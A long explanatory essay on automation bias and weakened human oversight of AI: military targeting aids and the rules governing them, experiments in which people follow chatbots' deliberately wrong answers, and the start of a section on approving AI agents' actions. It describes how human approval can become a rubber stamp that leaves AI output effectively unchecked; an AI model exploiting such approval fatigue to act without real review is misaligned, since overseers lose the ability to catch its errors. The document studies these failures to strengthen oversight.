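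The allegation deserves attention because it involves dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that appear at short notice rather than ones staff have prepared in advance. Cox quotes an American military instruction, since replaced, under which a forward observer or aircrew member typically estimates civilian harm in such strikes and gives the estimate aloud. The instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that increases risk, and says that someone should document the estimate for later review. If an AI tool supplies targets at this stage, people receive its advice when they have the least opportunity to check it, and those records may be the only way to find out whether anyone did.

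There is stronger evidence that militaries want AI to make targeting faster. The same column describes Project Maven, which the United States began in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence and targeting, with the explicit aim of speeding up decisions. The book attributed to Unit 8200's commander describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Software that only finds targets faster makes the approval bottleneck worse. Suppose ten analysts can each examine 20 targets a day. If the software raises the supply from 100 targets to 1,000, the army has to hire forty more analysts, leave 800 targets alone, or cut the time for each to a fifth. Filler argues that competition between states pushes militaries towards automation. Competition also makes it tempting to cut the time spent on each target.

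Soldiers may also be more inclined than other people to follow such tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons to expect this, including that the average officer may lack the technical background to understand AI's risks. It also cites Lyell and Coiera's observation that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate targeting tool would wrongly mark fewer people, but it could also make checking harder to sustain. An analyst who thoroughly examined 20 names a day would find about two mistakes a day if 10% were wrong, but only about one every five days if 1% were. On a list of 37,000 people, a 1% error rate would still leave 370 wrongly marked.

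## What human control of weapons requires when approval is routine

Governments often answer worries about AI in targeting by promising that a person will approve every attack, or will at least be able to stop it. The value of either promise depends on what that person does when more targets arrive than she can examine. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets during an officer's shift, 10 of them wrong, and she has time to examine 20 picked at random. When she examines a target, she has a 70% chance of catching it if it is wrong and never rejects it if it is right.

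| Arrangement | What happens to the other 80 | Attacks | Attacks on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | She leaves them unapproved | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| Consent | She approves them unexamined | 98.6 | 8.6 |
| Veto | They go ahead because she does not intervene | 98.6 | 8.6 |

Requiring the officer's consent works better than giving her a veto only if she lets 80 targets go and her superiors accept this. Once she approves by habit, the two rules lead to the same attacks. The consent rule still stops the system if she leaves her desk or loses her connection, and she may notice a glaring mistake, such as a hospital's name on the screen. It also makes someone answerable for the attack, though she may know only what the software showed her.

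### When advice works like a weapon

International talks have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons don't have to use AI, and some definitions include landmines. Military decision-support systems flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

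Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third, while decision-support systems can influence several. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if someone acts on it. That extra step is the main reason to consider decision support safer, but it protects nobody if the person always acts on the advice. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can turn the human into a "passive approver", and that the two technologies can be hard to tell apart in practice.

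The blurred line between decision support and autonomous weapons matters because rules usually depend on it. A treaty that covered only weapons operating without human intervention would not apply to software like Lavender, whose recommendations an officer reportedly approved in 20 seconds. A military could take an autonomous weapon, add an approval button that its crews always press, and argue that the treaty no longer applied. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious. They think states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, open separate talks, or do neither, and recommend that states consider whether separate talks are necessary.

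### Approving without deliberating

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, divides human control into five levels in *Staying in the loop* (2016):

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
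4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

At level 1, the commander must know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack and have enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and whom the attack might harm. She must also be able to call off the attack quickly. Sharkey would accept level 2 if the person choosing from the list deliberates in the same way. He rejects the other levels, including level 3, which many people mean by keeping a human in the loop.

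Sharkey's reasons come from the distinction psychologists make between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast, takes little effort, and works well for routine tasks such as driving a familiar road. Deliberate reasoning is slow and easily disrupted by hurry or distraction. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sharkey writes that people reasoning automatically suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour what they already believe, and overlook missing evidence.

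Suppose a drone films two men loading long tubes onto a truck, and software labels them a rocket team. An officer reasoning automatically sees rockets, takes the men's hurry as a sign of guilt, and doesn't wonder why there is no launcher. If she deliberated, she might ask whether local farmers use irrigation pipes. At level 3, she reads the label before forming her own view, and at level 4, the attack will also go ahead while she is still thinking.

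Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts' quick, intuitive judgements can be trustworthy when their environment is regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. An officer who approves distant strikes may never find out who was in the building, so she has little chance to develop reliable intuition.

Sharkey's levels describe how a system is designed to work, but habit can reduce human control in practice. An officer who always attacks the first target on a level 2 list is in effect working at level 3, and one who approves every target at level 3 is close to level 5.

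Some of Sharkey's evidence against level 3 comes from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argues that time pressure can worsen automation bias. Sharkey cites her experiment with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Cummings accepts high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely. She advises against them in military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable.

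Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain later measured how much one person can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), 42 US Navy personnel managed 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, reassigning them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggest that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Regulators could use this figure to set a workload limit, although reassigning a missile in time is a different skill from noticing that its target is a school.

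Training might help people use these tools better, but people with a little knowledge of AI may over-rely on it more than people with none. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most experience.

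On this evidence, a short introductory course could make sceptical recruits too trusting. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone. They compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and those people may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake. Their reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be, which suggests that a military can influence how much its operators trust a tool by how it describes the tool to them.

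### Binding rules

Campaigners for a treaty want the law to protect the conditions people need to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) starts from the existing legal duty to verify targets and weigh the likely harm to civilians, which people can fulfil only if they have the training, information and time. The organisation argues that a military that chooses to fight faster cannot use lack of time as an excuse. In 2025, British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype presented as cutting targeting from hours or days to minutes. If someone would have used the time saved to check for civilians, the military chose to give up that check.

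Human Rights Watch wants people to use military AI only at a speed and scale within their cognitive capacities. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt this and other safeguards. The moratorium would cover tools like Lavender. The organisation has separately called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. Its 2021 position would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after a weapon is activated but before it attacks (HeadTopics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The law would then protect the soldier, but the weapon might not recognise the change.

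Binding rules also address the pressure to compete on speed. A country that checks targets carefully on its own gives up some speed, whatever its enemies do, while a treaty would require the same care from every member. But states would find compliance hard to verify because the time an enemy's officers spend on each target is usually secret, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

The United States objects that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that no single threshold suits every weapon. A treaty that required human control without defining it could also fail, because a state could comply by putting a person in front of a screen. The proposals on speed and scale would prevent this, but they would also slow armies down most, so states have the most reason to resist them.

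### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would make forces less effective, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life.

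A good argument for this flexibility is that a ship's crew defending against missiles and an analyst choosing a house to bomb need very different amounts of time, so a rule written for one would not suit the other. The word "control" can also draw attention to who presses the button rather than how good the decision is. A person who understands a weapon well and sets it to attack only incoming missiles may exercise better judgement than someone who approves each shot without understanding what the screen shows.

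The 2023 directive requires realistic testing, legal review, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Clearer displays and better training address some of what went wrong with the Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

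But the directive sets no minimum time for examining a target and no maximum number of targets per operator. Its definitions also depend on whether an operator selects the target, and that selection may be nominal. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition has hardly changed from the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found, identified and ranked them. If the operator accepts every suggestion, the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous and avoid the special review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating.

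The senior review also has weaknesses. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive it when there is an urgent military need, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships, where attacks may come too fast for a person to approve each response, are also exempt.

A survey of Pentagon AI projects gives some reason to doubt that testing and training will fill the gap. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's "responsible AI" guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for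 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a flexible standard depends on people with the expertise to apply it, and the Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts in the office that helps staff understand the guidelines.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the American approach is plausible for short, narrow engagements but doubtful for a long campaign with thousands of targets. The article recommends minimum review procedures, clearer explanations from the software and stricter control of the riskiest functions. Testers could also give operators a full day's queue from a targeting tool, include some deliberately wrong targets, and count how many the operators reject. Testing the software alone would not show how often operators catch wrong targets.

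The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any rapid revision, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. A weakness of relying on national policy is that a government can rewrite it when it finds the policy inconvenient. The Pentagon has also opposed limits from outside. When the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous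 Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

### Control before the attack

Some military planners think war will become too fast for people to approve each attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor, which shifts human control from consent towards veto. It also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the doctrine seems to describe what the Pentagon expects more than what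 it does now.

If meaningful approval is impossible, requiring it may do harm. An operator with two seconds to judge an incoming missile can add delay but hardly any judgement, and she may be blamed for a decision she had no time to make. People can think more carefully before the weapon is used, when they can test it, restrict it to certain kinds of target, confine it to one area for one hour, limit its shots, and write rules of engagement for when to switch it off. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States similarly argued that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

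Even the ICRC accepts part of this argument. Gisel pointed out that crews already oversee ship defences without approving each strike, and he considers the risks relatively limited when the targets are fast missiles with recognisable signatures on the high seas. The disagreement is over how far this example applies to other settings. A missile cannot surrender, and few civilians are nearby at sea. A limit that works there could be useless in a city, where a man may pick up a rifle and put it down within the hour.

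Limits that commanders set in advance can also become default rules. They may stay in place after the situation has changed, as when Patriot's settings for missile attacks remained in force in skies full of friendly aircraft. Sharkey's requirement that a commander know the situation at the time of the attack would guard against this, but it is hard to meet with a weapon that may fire an hour after someone launches it. A shorter time limit would leave less time for the situation to change, but it would also make the weapon less useful.

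The case for giving up individual approval is much weaker for most planned attacks than for missile defence, where the enemy sets the deadline, because Human Rights Watch's objection to self-imposed haste applies to those attacks. The new American doctrine covers targeting generally, which is a reason to worry that an exception suited to missile defence will spread.

### Where the UN talks stand

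Governments have debated these positions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

In March 2026, more than 70 states in the convention's expert group supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The draft under discussion included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer approving a target every 20 seconds might fail either test, but neither phrase specifies how much time would be enough. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group later reached consensus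 on elements of a possible set of rules but did not settle whether they would be binding.

The convention's review conference was supposed to decide what to do with those elements. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result.

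Early on 21 November 2026 the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The same states can still block a treaty in 2028. Because the mandate concerns autonomous weapons, even a strong treaty might not cover decision aids whose users approve everything.

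### Time, information and workload

The proposals differ in how much they would change for an officer with a queue of targets.

| Proposal | Time to examine a target | Information | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each attack | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| A person must be able to stop an attack | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Sharkey's level 1 | Enough to deliberate | Current knowledge of the target area | Limited indirectly, by the time each target takes |
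| Human Rights Watch | Within users' cognitive capacities | Systems that users can explain and trace | Limits on speed and scale |
| ICRC limits on autonomous weapons | Time for a person to intervene | Predictable effects | Limits on area, duration and scale of attacks |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No minimum | Clear controls, feedback and training | No limit |
| Lieber Institute article | Minimum review procedures | Clearer explanations from the software | Not addressed directly |

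The first two rows require only that a person be present. A minimum review time would be an improvement, but an officer could let the time pass without looking at the evidence, and an army could meet it by reviewing only the easiest targets properly. Better information doesn't help an officer who has no time to read it. A limit on workload is harder to evade, because it makes the army slow the flow of targets or assign more people.

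An army could use Cummings and Guerlain's threshold of 70% busy time to limit how many targets each officer examines. At that level, an officer works for 42 minutes in each hour. If a proper examination takes eight minutes, she can complete five an hour, so a unit that wants to examine 40 targets an hour needs eight officers. The threshold comes from a different task, so the army would have to test it on target examination. The 2023 directive doesn't require this calculation, and a commander who gave all 40 targets to one officer could still claim that she was exercising an appropriate level of judgement.

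## Chatbot answers adopted without checking

Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home can take as long as she likes, and nobody will penalise her for disagreeing with the answer. She has no queue of targets, no quota and no commander demanding more approvals. If people still adopt a chatbot's answers without checking them in these conditions, overload and pressure from an organisation can't be the whole explanation.

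A chatbot also makes it harder to judge when a check is worth making, which by the earlier formula is when L[e·d − (1−e)·f] > c. The licensing software does one job, so it has a single, measurable error rate, e. A chatbot answers questions about tax, medicine and old films in the same fluent prose, but e may be tiny for one subject and large for another, and few users ask enough questions of one kind to find out. The chance of catching a wrong answer, d, depends on what the user already knows, and people tend to ask about things they don't know. A chatbot user also has to find another source to check against, which raises c, whereas a pilot has gauges next to the warning light.

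### Puzzles with a chatbot that was often wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use a chatbot on problems whose answers they could have checked. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

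Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example of the same type, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. The pen costs 50p. The tempting answer is £1, but then the notebook would cost £11 and the pair £12. Checking an answer this way takes a few seconds, although finding the right one takes some thought.

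Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often. It gave a short, confident justification each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the problems.

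| Experiment | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong answers followed, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

People who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it about four times in five, but many of them would have made the same mistake alone. In the first experiment, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems, including those on which nobody consulted it. If it had no effect on the problems where it wasn't consulted, then in about 27 of every 100 consultations people got a problem wrong that they would have got right alone. In about 53 more, they followed the chatbot but would probably have been wrong anyway. Similarly, nearly half of the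 medical students missed the dangerous medicine when they had no alert.

Giving the chatbot's wrong answer doesn't prove that a participant failed to think. She might have arrived at £1 herself, asked the chatbot and been reassured when it gave the same answer. Shaw and Nave recorded who opened the chat and what each participant answered, so they could not distinguish her from someone who copied the answer without reading the problem.

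Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Average accuracy also rose, from about 46% to 51%, because the right answers helped more than the wrong ones hurt, so some of the added confidence was justified. But confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each problem and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

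### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Their accuracy without the chatbot was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for those with no time limit. But when they consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about as often as the others (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

Time pressure mainly affected what happened when people disagreed with the chatbot. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the problem correctly 19.7% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6.2% of the time, and in another 13.8% of cases they rejected the answer but gave a different wrong one. The formula's d, the chance that a check leads to the right decision, can therefore fall because people lack time to work out a better answer, even if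 they are just as sceptical.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, so d rose without an increase in f, the chance of rejecting good advice.

The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points on problems without the chatbot, but by only 15 on problems where it was wrong. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 18.7 points in the group given the bonus and feedback, and by 11.7 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, since each participant solved just one problem without the chatbot. Still, some of the extra rejections of wrong answers probably came from people working harder on every problem rather than becoming more suspicious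 of the chatbot.

A bonus raises L, the loss that the person checking bears from a mistake, while feedback gives her information about e. Shaw and Nave gave both to the same people, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more. Other results suggest that money alone has less effect, as does a general warning. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high-school students adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions on maths puzzles. Giving some of the students a short text about how ChatGPT works and its limits did not reduce their over-reliance.

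Rewards for checking also become harder to design as the tool improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that organisations may find it more difficult and costly to motivate people to oversee a more reliable AI. Suppose an employer pays for each error caught, and a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the reward has to be about 57 minutes' pay to make checking worthwhile. If the error rate is 0.5%, the reward has to be more than nine hours' pay, and a careful employee could check for days without earning one.

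### Whether following is sensible

People have good reason to follow a tool they know is usually more accurate than they are. Shaw and Nave accept this, and their figures support it. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people used the chatbot in the same way whatever its error rate, it would help them overall until it was wrong on about 64% of problems. Most participants had presumably used chatbots that did much better than that. They also had nothing to gain from a right answer, so even a check that took seconds may not have seemed worth making.

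That defence is weaker for the people who could earn money. They had a reason to check, had seen the chatbot fail, and could still test an answer quickly, yet they followed most of the wrong answers they received.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible deference to AI by asking questions it nearly always got wrong. They chose small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because online text rarely mentions them. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for its advice declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

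Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Even when the researchers reminded them of this before every question, those with access to AI declined only 8% of questions, while those without it declined 41%. The payments did lead people to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unasked, as summaries now do in many search engines, people declined 7% of questions with payments and 1% without.

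The researchers argue that relying on advice that is usually wrong can't be sensible delegation, but that depends on what the participants could have known. They had little reason to suspect that the questions had been chosen to defeat the AI, and several newer chatbots often answered all but the hardest question correctly. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever someone thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI and a payment at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them probably thought answering was worthwhile. They were wrong about the AI, so they did overtrust it, but their choices were reasonable given what they believed.

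This defence is harder to make for an older result, from the trust game described earlier. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reported that AI advice raised cooperation from 6% to 44% among people who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate. Unlike the film participants, who had no evidence of their own to set against the advice, these people had just formed a judgement from evidence in front of them, and many acted against that judgement.

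People might do better if they generally followed chatbots but checked the answers most likely to be wrong. That requires knowing when chatbots are likely to fail, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives reason to doubt that people do. When the chatbot was right, people who thought the question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to disagree with it, and so to get the answer wrong. Advice to be suspicious of difficult questions could therefore lead people to reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Asking a second chatbot takes little effort but may not add independent information. Marcoccia and colleagues put their hardest film question to three leading models, and all three got it wrong.

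### When a correction takes more work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), supports that claim but presents the overall effect as less worrying.

Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions and made four of the last seven wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. They handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for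 the others, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants.

In the formula, the extra work adds to c, but only when someone rejects the suggestion. It lowers both d and f, and which matters more depends on how good the tool is. Suppose it lowers each by five percentage points. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, accuracy falls by 0.7 points. If one in twenty is wrong, accuracy rises by 4.5 points, because there are many more good suggestions that people could wrongly reject. Making corrections laborious could therefore improve results with an accurate tool, unless a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless correction, as it easily might in medicine.

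The experiment also measured how much catching errors depends on knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the errors with a changed digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although the rules were on every screen. Chatbot users often face this last kind of error, which they can't find by comparing two numbers.

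A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This weakens the case for early failures as a remedy, which had seemed promising in the space-capsule experiments. But the participants had to judge every figure anyway, so Beck and colleagues suggest they may already have been checking as well as they could.

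Attitudes towards AI mattered more in Beck and colleagues' study, where people who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and sceptics were more accurate overall. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, but they measured trust after the puzzles, when using the chatbot could already have affected it. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task, in a survey that 1,230 of the participants had completed. Their result is therefore better evidence that overtrust comes before the acceptance of wrong answers, though sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them careful.

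### Reliance that builds up

The puzzle and table tasks took minutes, but many people use chatbots every day. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. In his later account of this research, Spatola writes that assistance built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the system were then less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance.

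The space-capsule students, by contrast, kept checking after a run of correct diagnoses. But they had just learned how to check, and they could see the readings they needed with one click. Someone who receives only answers doesn't practice the steps that would reveal a wrong one.

This kind of reliance lowers d. If d falls from 70% to 20% in the licensing example, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. Someone who has lost the skill by not checking may then be right that her checks aren't worth making.

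Other research finds that using AI help can weaken people's later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the two effects named in its title. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it to judge news stories, but their unaided performance did not improve over time. According to a press summary of the study relayed by MIT News in *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, people's unaided ability to detect fake news declined by 15%. The summary also distinguishes chatbots that "tell" from those that "ask" and suggests that asking is better for learning. However, a chatbot that responds with questions takes longer to use, and people in a hurry might switch to one that answers directly.

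### Answering before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca and her colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2021. They tested "cognitive forcing", which adds an obstacle meant to make people think before they accept advice, such as having to give their own answer first. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes others, such as a checklist or a timer that blocks a quick response. Buçinca's experiment had 200 participants from an online marketplace for small jobs. When the simulated AI was set up to give wrong answers, participants who faced obstacles did better than those who saw explanations, but they disliked the obstacles.

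Answering first raises d because the person has her own answer to compare with the advice. But she has to spend most of c in advance, whether or not the check is worth making. Suppose the licensing official needs five minutes to reach her own decision on a file. At the original error rate of 5%, a check saves at most 2.1 minutes on average, so she would lose about three minutes a file by following the rule. The rule makes more sense for a few decisions with serious consequences than for everything people ask a chatbot.

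Answering before seeing the tool's answer also works badly when the person and the tool make the same mistake. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Many of them had presumably fallen for the tempting answer, and if a chatbot had then given them the same answer, they would have had no disagreement to investigate. The pathologists' harmful switches also suggest that answering first doesn't always protect people who were right.

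Results from online workers may exaggerate both automation bias and the benefit of measures to reduce it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments that found this bias gave such workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it. An obstacle that stops someone from rushing may only irritate an expert who would have checked anyway, though the experiments with doctors show that experts do not always check.

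### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Designers have often hoped that people would catch more errors if the tool explained its answers. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. Spatola cites a similar conclusion from a Stanford analysis, that explanations help mainly when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a real incentive to scrutinise the answer.

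For example, finding the way out of a large maze may take several minutes, but if the tool draws its route, a person can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. The drawing lowers c and probably raises d. A written claim that the route is the shortest does neither, because the person would still have to solve the maze to test it.

Later tests suggest that this condition is hard to meet. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that show which features of a case led to the AI's recommendation. These reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. Someone who can't tell which features ought to matter learns little from a list of them. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* reports that people relied on the AI too much when decisions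 demanded a lot of mental work and about the right amount when they didn't, and that explanations made no significant difference in either case.

The same model produces both a chatbot's answer and its explanation, so reading the explanation adds no independent information and does not count as checking in the sense used here. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study justified its wrong answers too, and people followed most of them. A link to a source could help, but only if the user opens it and knows enough to tell whether the source supports the answer.

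## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It can therefore act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person uses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works directly on a programmer's files. To fix one bug, it may edit two files, install a package, run the tests, edit again and upload the result.

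Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the product's original default, under which the agent asked for approval before every file edit and command. The programmer saw each proposed action in a permission prompt, and the agent waited for her consent before proceeding.

A single task can produce dozens of these approval requests. Programmers face dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of a project, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They become overloaded, as the licensing official did, and the agent also sits idle while they read.

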